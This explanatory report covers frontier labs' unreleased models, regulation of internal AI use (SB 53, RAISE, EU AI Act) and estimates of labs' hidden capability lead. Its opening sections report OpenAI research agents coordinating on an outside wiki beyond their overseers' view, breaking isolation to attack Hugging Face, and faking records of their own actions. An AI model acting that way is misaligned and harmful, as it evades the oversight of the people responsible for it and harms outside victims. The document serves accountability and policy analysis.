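The Nightingale researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI. Willison's timeline shows the edits falling to zero on 22 June. If OpenAI staff shut the agents down that day, then 19 days before the attack on Hugging Face, someone at the company knew that its agents were coordinating on an outside website. The evidence is circumstantial, and whoever stopped the agents may not have told the people who handled the July alerts.

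Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports OpenAI's defence that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when. On 9 September Fortune reported, again based on outsiders' research, that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

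Another incident, on 18 June, involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

| Incident | Start | When OpenAI knew | When others heard of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | After 9 days | After 9 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (the public) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | After 44 to 74 days | After 84 days (the Australian government) |
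| German wiki | 24 May | Undisclosed, possibly within 29 days | After 103 days (the public) |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose in the case where the victim had already gone public. Three incidents are too few to prove a pattern, and the Hugging Face break-in was also the most serious and the easiest to detect. But by the time OpenAI made the link, Hugging Face had its own logs and a police report, so staying silent would have been much riskier.

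### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them, one of which it had added. It could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement.

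The investigators had access to the message board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers, whom they interviewed. On their early visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger one, which led them to revise and expand their findings. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. One of those redactions covered how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

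They couldn't run that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of looking for it themselves. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that outside investigators should examine root causes and planned countermeasures, a process that could take weeks or months.

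Outsiders learned of the wider pattern anyway. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues mention that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The wiki story broke nine days later.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves. Most transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is nearly twice what Epoch AI spent on all of Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems. Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They caught several errors by its agents. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had faked some records of their own actions. These fakes were obvious small tests, but the investigators might have missed more skilful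 ones.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on labs for access and want to keep good relations with them. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their account of what the agents did is probably reliable, since it rests on many records and is unflattering to OpenAI. It includes much less about why OpenAI didn't stop the agents, because that was outside the agreement.

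### What an outside body would have needed beforehand

Some facts about the run could have alerted an outsider before 11 July, including that OpenAI had trained a model for persistence and teamwork and was running it without its usual safeguards. A body that tests models only before release would never have seen that model.

Scale mattered just as much. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board, a test with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of showing this, while a run of 20,000 would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.9999^20,000). Once one agent had set up a board, others found it and joined, which a test of isolated agents couldn't show. An outside body would therefore have needed to know how many agents were running at once, for how long, and which internal services they shared.

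It would also have needed to know which runs OpenAI was monitoring and who could stop them. OpenAI already had software that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had focused on internal coding rather than research runs such as these tests. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This kind of monitoring may also be becoming less useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI's tests found that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

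Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from these facts, but an outside body that had them could have asked why OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service. A legal duty to report incidents might not have been enough, because in June the staff on call didn't think they had an incident serious enough to stop the test.

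Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. It brought in METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike, and its technical report describes the alerts its staff had mishandled. It paused some training, although most of the freed chips went to its other research. Anthropic discovered its own models' attacks only after OpenAI's announcement.

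Without the attack, outsiders would probably still not know that the internal model existed or that OpenAI ran so many agents for days at a time. They hear about such runs mostly when the agents leave traces on someone else's computers. In late June, agents took over one of OpenAI's internal services, but the public learned of this only after agents had gone on to attack another company.

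## Laws and proposals on AI used inside the companies

Before July 2026, OpenAI had little reason to tell outsiders how many agents it was running in its hacking tests, though a law could have given it one. Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model, but California, New York and the European Union have passed rules that also cover models a company never sells. These rules mostly require the company to provide its own assessment of the dangers, and none clearly requires it to report how many agents it runs.

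### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text. The law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

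SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's staff never needs a report.

Large developers have other duties that do cover internal use. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how they review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle the risk that a model used in-house will get around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

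That last duty covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem posed no such risk, so OpenAI could have left them out of its summary. A large lead in mathematics or research isn't in itself a catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't mention inference budgets or numbers of agents.

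Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and state whether it involved internal use. If someone might die or be seriously hurt, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit three of the four kinds of incident, because it killed and injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke their isolation and faked some records, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

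Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without the companies' names. The 15 days also start at discovery, so the rule wouldn't have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff didn't recognise what they were looking at.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. At October's rate of use, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile uses $1 million of inference in about 43 working days. The law may have more effect through its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its protection for whistleblowers. The law protects staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. These new protections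 don't cover staff who talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. New York now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

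Those developers will send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Kwon and Casper, who studied RAISE before Hochul signed the amendments, list two other differences: large developers must register with the department and renew every two years, and RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

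The Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This probably excludes few models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices there, but a lab could keep an experimental model away from its New York staff.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York regulator's rulemaking power as broad, so the regulator might be able to ask for inference budgets or the number of agents in use without a new law. California would probably need a new law, although a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

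Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. This could be an improvement, since neither California nor New York requires independent checks of what a company reports. But checking a company's published safety documents wouldn't reveal much about in-house use. An auditor would also need records of which models the staff run, with what permissions and at what scale.

### The European Union

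The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's figure. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model used only in-house. Its duties for models begin when a company places a model on the market, and in-house use doesn't count as that. Its rules for AI systems, meaning models with the software around them, also apply when a company puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use".

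Under Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a company's model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper point out that staff nearly always use a model through tools and other software, so most in-house use in the EU would bring the model under the Act.

The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper argue that this doesn't cover a lab that uses AI to develop its next commercial model. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could claim this exception for its research agents, and a regulator could reply that research is essential to the lab's products. The boundaries are untested. The Act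 also covers internal use only if it takes place in the EU, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that only staff in California can access.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, deals with inference much more directly. Its chapter on the most capable models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that risk assessment should include the software around a model and "the computing resources available at inference". According to Kwon and Casper, a change in inference compute can call for a new evaluation, and an increase can require the company to update its report on the model. On paper, the EU's rules therefore cover the model, the budget and the harness, the three parts of a lab's lead.

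In practice they would reveal much less about an in-house model. The company decides whether a change is big enough to matter. It has to submit the detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of what a model can do, only when it places the model on the market. If regulators treat a model as purely internal, they mainly get the company's general description of its safety procedures, plus the reports of serious incidents that the Code requires throughout a model's life.

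| Law | What triggers it | What a company reports about a model it never sells | To whom and how often | Inference budgets or agent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, with incidents within 15 days | Neither |
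| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53, for models with a link to New York | The same, plus registration of the company | Department of Financial Services, every three months, with incidents within 72 hours | No known provision |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission, and use in the EU | Its general safety framework and serious incidents | EU regulators, mainly after a significant change or an incident | Inference budgets count in risk assessment, but agent numbers aren't reported |

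### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compare these laws and identify three gaps. The laws are unclear about which in-house systems they cover, assessments happen at particular moments although in-house systems keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves what a company is running.

The scope is unclear partly because neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would count as extensive use on any definition, so the vagueness matters more for experimental models that a few researchers use for important work.

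The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deploying a system without complying applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful system internally for years without triggering the ban.

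Reporting every three months is also slow compared with how fast labs now work. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it started training the model behind it, so all of that could happen between two reports. Both states let the company decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, and a lab that makes small changes every day might never reach that point.

The lack of information is the hardest gap to close, because regulators need some information before they can request more. A regulator can demand documents only from a company it knows is covered, about systems it knows exist. New York's register will show which companies to ask but not which models they run. The summaries that the two states receive don't have to include test data, so officials will have to rely on the company's own account of what a model can do.

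Anthropic told the public about Model 2 in a report that its own policy required, and the report disclosed that the company hadn't run its full set of tests on the model. California may have received a confidential summary that covered the model, but SB 53 wouldn't have required Anthropic to publish anything about Model 2.

### Thresholds that count only training

These laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. In a February 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord showed how a model below such a threshold could still perform like one above it. He gave the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, which might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user scales up inference by a factor of 10,000.

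Ord's looser estimate is that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times the training compute, so 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to 81 to 10,000 times the training compute. If the gains didn't level off, his model would perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 operations. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, and nearly all of it is above California's.

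DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, is a real example of a strong model that the thresholds missed. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds. Better training methods probably explain part of this result.

Ord's point applies less to the largest labs. Their best models probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a company that has trained one such model counts as a developer under SB 53. But the internal-use summaries cover only risks from the company's frontier models. Experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that teams of agents on a small model can sometimes beat a frontier model at the same cost. A lab could therefore get frontier results in-house from a smaller model that the law doesn't cover.

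The EU has a partial remedy in the Commission's power to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. This works for a model like R1, which anyone can test, but the Commission would have to learn that an in-house model exists before it could designate it. In a note on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the strictest duties, and that the 10^25 threshold may have suited the Act when it passed but might soon stop working.

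*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU AI Act, a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, and the UK's emerging code as not addressing inference. Inference does not trigger duties under any of the three, but the paper omits the EU Code, under which inference matters once a model is covered.

Lawmakers could add inference to the threshold, but Ord saw a problem with this. The threshold would then depend on what someone does with a model as well as on the model itself. The quantities are awkward too. By Ord's rough arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters uses about a trillion operations per token. The 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof would then come to about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is roughly 1% of the EU's threshold and 0.1% of California's. (OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, so this could be off by a large factor.)

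So adding that run to a model's training total would barely change the total. A separate limit on a model's total inference wouldn't distinguish the run from ordinary use either, because 130 million ordinary answers of a thousand tokens also take 130 billion tokens, and a popular product quickly passes that number. The threshold would have to apply to a single task or project, and usually only the company can see how much inference each one uses.

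Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU Code. Companies would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to a model, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The tests would fix the problem AISI found, that a tight token limit hides what a model can do. But declaring only the budget per call would miss most of what labs do in-house. The Navier–Stokes run, for example, was unusual because it used 10,000 agents. To be useful, a declaration would also need to cover the total budget for a task and the number of agents working on it.

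### Proposals for seeing inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Apollo Research published in April 2025, was an early attempt to design rules for AI systems used in-house. It concentrates on two dangers. An AI system that secretly pursues its own goals could gain influence over the research that produces its successors, or a company could use AI to accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone noticed. The paper recommends that companies test systems for scheming before using them in-house, set tiered rules on which staff can use a system and for what, and have a dedicated team and an oversight board supervise that use. It also recommends that companies write a system card before their staff start using a model, share it with cleared staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

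Its survey of more than 20 legal texts found that most could be read as covering internal use because they defined "deploy" broadly. California and New York then ruled out that reading by defining the word as giving third parties access, but they added separate clauses on internal use. Companies are still not legally required to produce a system card before using a model in-house. Anthropic took a partial step by reviewing Model 2 before its staff used it.

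Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, argues for government oversight of internal AI on national security grounds. It says a foreign government trying to overtake American labs has more to gain from stealing an unreleased model than one already on sale. It also warns that a saboteur could tamper with a model that helps train its successors, and the damage would carry over into all of them. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. They also want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests some models before release, to test them earlier.

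One proposal is to use the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use a new model to fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. Anthropic did almost exactly this with Mythos in 2026 through Project Glasswing, though no law required it to and Anthropic chose the participants.

OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of automated AI research. This would address the labs' hidden lead over publicly available AI more directly than SB 53 does, because it would measure how much of the work AI does, whether or not anyone considers it dangerous. The main difficulty would be agreeing on a unit, since OpenAI's agent-workdays and Anthropic's count of running agents are hard to compare.

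In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside the labs, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Kwon and Casper describe a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors on site at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

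An embedded evaluator could have asked about the improvised message boards in June, when the answer might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But evaluators work at a lab only with its permission and don't have the legal powers of a nuclear inspector. In 2026, for example, OpenAI limited what METR could investigate, and Anthropic limited what it could publish.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's effect on in-house use will depend on whether the auditors can see unreleased models and the records of large agent runs, and on whether anyone outside the company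 learns what they find.

Many of the tools for closer checks already exist. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI at the inference stage and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. The ratings are mostly his own; a second person checked seven and agreed on five. He adds that this readiness depends on the company running the model cooperating. With in-house use, that company is also the one regulators want to check.

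### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", gave the perplexity figures for OpenAI's models and proposed limits on AI development itself. He suggested that all developers promise not to go beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone would be a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

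The logarithm of a model's perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that this logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to about 45% or more.

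A limit of this kind would avoid the problem of defining deployment, which is a big advantage over rules that begin at release. A lab can measure perplexity as soon as it has trained a model, so the limit would apply equally to Model 2 and to a product.

But perplexity measures only the model, so it stays the same whether a lab runs one copy for a minute or 10,000 copies for 88 hours. A lab that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep gaining capability from longer runs, better harnesses and more reinforcement learning. Pachocki wrote that the limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include results at large inference budgets, but he did not specify a first limit or a date.

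PYMNTS reports other objections. Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Labs split text into tokens differently and could choose different test texts, so a shared limit would need a shared test, and nobody has settled who would run it. Altman backed the proposal and, according to NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026), linked it to the White House accord. Reuters mentioned no response from other labs or regulators.

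### Objections to more disclosure

Details of how a company trains and tests an unreleased model can be very valuable to its rivals, and Kwon and Casper accept this as a legitimate concern. They answer that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already inspect confidential material without publishing it. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they explain what kind of information they removed. Confidential reports could help regulators see how far a company's internal AI is ahead of what the public can use, but forecasters and the public would still know only what the company chose to publish.

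Reports can also leak, and one that lists a lab's unreleased models and what they can do would show a foreign intelligence service what to steal. According to Acharya and Delaney, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. California limits access to the internal-use reports to officials who need to see them. Asking for less sensitive facts would be safer still. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on their agents, which suggests that they don't consider such totals sensitive.

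Companies also object to the work that reporting requires. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on the draft EU Code in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that reporting every six months would take safety engineers away from their work to write redundant documents. It proposes updates only after major shifts in a model's risk. The objection is fair for long written assessments, especially of systems that change every week, but much weaker for automatic records, because the labs already log what their agents do and add up the cost. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep such logs continuously and let regulators inspect them.

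Strict rules on release could also push labs to keep more models in-house. AI Frontiers points out that companies already have a commercial reason to do this, because selling a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up their competitors. Burdensome legal requirements at release would add another reason. The public would then lose access to the models kept in-house and the chance to learn from using them.

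So far, these laws probably give companies little reason to hold models back. Under SB 53, a company can meet its main duty at release with the system card it already publishes, so keeping a model in-house saves it little work. Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos and OpenAI's for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have been safety and cost. The difference in obligations is larger in the EU, where a company that releases a model owes regulators a detailed report, while one that keeps it in-house may owe them only a general description of its procedures. Kwon and Casper would apply the same safety and security requirements to in-house systems as to comparable released ones. A company would then have no legal advantage in keeping a model to itself, although regulators would still need a way to find out that the model exists.

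## How large the lead is and what it does to outside forecasts

No law yet requires labs to report how far their best internal results are ahead of their products, so outsiders must estimate the lead from publicly known cases. In the table, a public equivalent is something that did about as well and could be bought by customers or downloaded by anyone.

| Case | What was ahead | Months to a public equivalent | What outsiders learned at the time | How sure the estimate is |
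|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | Budget, and a model trained on the puzzles | 14 at most | Scores and token counts, the same day | High for the budget gap, but the months are an upper limit |
| Olympiad systems, July 2025 | Model and budget, in unknown shares | Under 1 for the exam score, 4 for an open-weight model, 7 for Google's product | Scores and proofs, no computing figures | Fairly high for the dates, low for the shares |
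| Claude Mythos, February 2026 | Model | 3.5 for a comparable model, over 9 for its full hacking ability | Nothing until a leak a month later | High |
| Research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Budget, harness and early access to models | No single capability to match | Totals that each company chose and counted | Low |
| Model 2, by July 2026 | Model, by a little | Unknown | Two scores and a description, at least a month later | Moderate, from Anthropic's own tests |
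| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Model, budget and an improvised harness | Unknown | OpenAI's role after 10 days, details after 46 | High for the events, low for the size of the lead |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems, September 2026 | Model, at equal budgets | About 0 | Costs and attempts, from Epoch AI | High |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Model and a very large budget | None known after 2.5 | Tokens, agents and hours, but not the model's name | High for the budget, low for the shares |
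| Riemann proof, November 2026 | Model, budget and an expert | None known yet | The proof, but no computing figures | Low |

Where a lab's internal capability has since become publicly available, the wait lasted between almost nothing and 14 months, and the best-documented waits lasted three to seven months. These figures probably understate leads in general. Nobody can measure a wait until it ends, so the longest ones are missing. Labs also publicise a model most when they are about to sell it, which further skews the record towards short waits.

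Alpöge's note on the Riemann proof didn't name the version of Claude he used, but Axios has since reported that it was an unreleased one, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. So the proof involved a model the public couldn't use, as well as whatever Alpöge and the inference budget contributed.

A lab's lead over the public can also last longer than its lead over a rival. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Customers still had no known way to get either result.

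### From a budget multiple to a number of years

If a lab's lead comes only from its budget, falling prices will eventually close it. Suppose customers will pay an amount B for some task, and a lab pays M times as much. If the price of the same result falls by a factor of k each year, after t years it costs M × B / k^t. Customers can afford it once k^t equals M, which gives

t = ln M / ln k

Estimates of k vary a lot. FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate was a median factor of 50 a year. The table applies these rates to several budget multiples. The last row compares the Navier–Stokes proof, at about $10 million, with the $300 that Epoch allowed for each Erdős problem.

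| Lab's budget as a multiple of the customer's | Years if k = 5 | Years if k = 10 | Years if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 35,000 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Because t grows with the logarithm of M, each further tenfold increase in a lab's spending adds only one year to its lead if k is 10. Small multiples give short leads. One of Astra's solutions to Erdős problem 1 cost $405, above the $300 limit, and at k = 10 its price would fall below the limit in under two months.

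M has to be a ratio of spending on the same task. At October's rate of $2,400 per working day, OpenAI's median researcher would use about 250 times as much in a year as a $200-a-month subscriber pays. But that money covers many tasks, so setting M = 250 would exaggerate the lead on any one of them. Customers may also become willing to pay more. If their budgets grow by a factor of g each year, the denominator becomes ln k + ln g. With k = 10 and budgets doubling every year, the lead from a multiple of 100 lasts about 1.5 years instead of 2.

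The formula fails when no public model can do the task at any price. Many customers could have afforded the tokens for Claude's zeta result, so the formula predicts almost no wait for them, but nobody has shown that a model on sale could produce that result. In the earlier calculation of repeated attempts, p may be zero for every public model, in which case cheaper attempts don't help. Customers have to wait for a capable enough model to go on sale before the price matters.

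Prices also fall unevenly, with Epoch's estimates ranging from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. A multiple of 100 lasts about 25 months at the slowest rate and 8 months at the fastest. Prices fell faster still on ARC-AGI-1, at least by list prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the o3 preview's larger setting about 14 months later at nearly 9,000 times lower cost, which comes to about 2,400 times a year. Developers had plenty of reason to train on a famous public benchmark, so there is little reason to expect prices to fall as fast for unfamiliar research problems, where k is unknown.

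### A few months, or a widening gap?

People who think the lead is small mostly point to competition. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. She was in a position to know, but she was also defending a strategy of letting the public get used to AI gradually. Six months later, OpenAI previewed o3.

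Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are close behind despite having less training compute and worse data. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted for its AECI.

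Public leads among the top labs are short too. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab that kept its best model off the market for a year would therefore probably see a competitor sell something better. Competition would no longer limit the gap between labs and the public if several labs held back at once, as some of their staff have been discussing.

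Scarce computing should also limit the budget gap, because a lab that uses tokens in-house gives up sales. But scarcity can widen the model gap if a lab delays releasing a model because it is expensive to run, as may have happened with Mythos.

The belief that the gap is widening rests on two kinds of evidence. Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the ones on sale and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models. If labs did that, the gap would grow for as long as internal progress continued. (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* mentions a "widening gap" in its summary, but that gap is between what the systems can do and what people can control. It isn't a measurement of internal models against public ones.)

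The other evidence concerns whether a lab's private lead compounds. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, as saying that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said productivity had jumped so much that his group would ship some products six months earlier than planned. Liberty, who writes a newsletter on business and technology, argues that what matters is whether a private lead compounds faster than the technology spreads. If each unreleased model helps build the next, a lab could regain its lead after every release. Meta, which reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, would then always be buying a model that its maker had already surpassed.

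Sottiaux's enthusiastic post comes from someone with a product to sell, and it is about shipping software, not building better models. Liberty also concedes that, given the dates, Astra may not have been able to help build the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. METR found that progress at Anthropic looked faster when unreleased models were counted, which is better evidence for a widening gap, though it covers only one company.

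Both sides could be right, because one may be measuring the lead in months and the other in capability. The gap in capability is roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the delay before release. At 14 points a year on the ECI, a delay of 3.5 months is worth about 4 points. If progress doubled in speed and the delay stayed the same, the gap would be about 8 points. Staff who used the internal model every day would notice the larger gap, even though the lead in months had not changed.

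### Testing the lead against Epoch's index

If labs were building up a stock of better models and then releasing them, the public index should jump at each release. The table shows some of the models that set records on the index. The last column gives the gain expected over the same period at a steady 14 points a year.

| Record model | Release date | ECI | Gain since the row above | Gain expected at 14 a year |
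|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

(Epoch AI published Astra's score on its own page in September. The other scores come from an earlier edition of the index.)

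Over the whole period the index rose 19.9 points, compared with an expected 19.4. The largest excess, in April, was 1.5 points, or just over a month of normal progress. Even that may be noise, because Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is nearly 12 points wide. Another edition of the index gives the model 159.4, which would make the April gain smaller than expected and Astra's larger. So there is no sign in the public record that labs have been releasing a large backlog.

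The release of Fable 5 is a more direct test, since Anthropic's staff had been using a model of the same class for months. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on 9 June, 2.7 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. That gain is equal to a little over two months of normal progress, but it was a jump only among Anthropic's models, because GPT-5.5 Pro already had about the same score.

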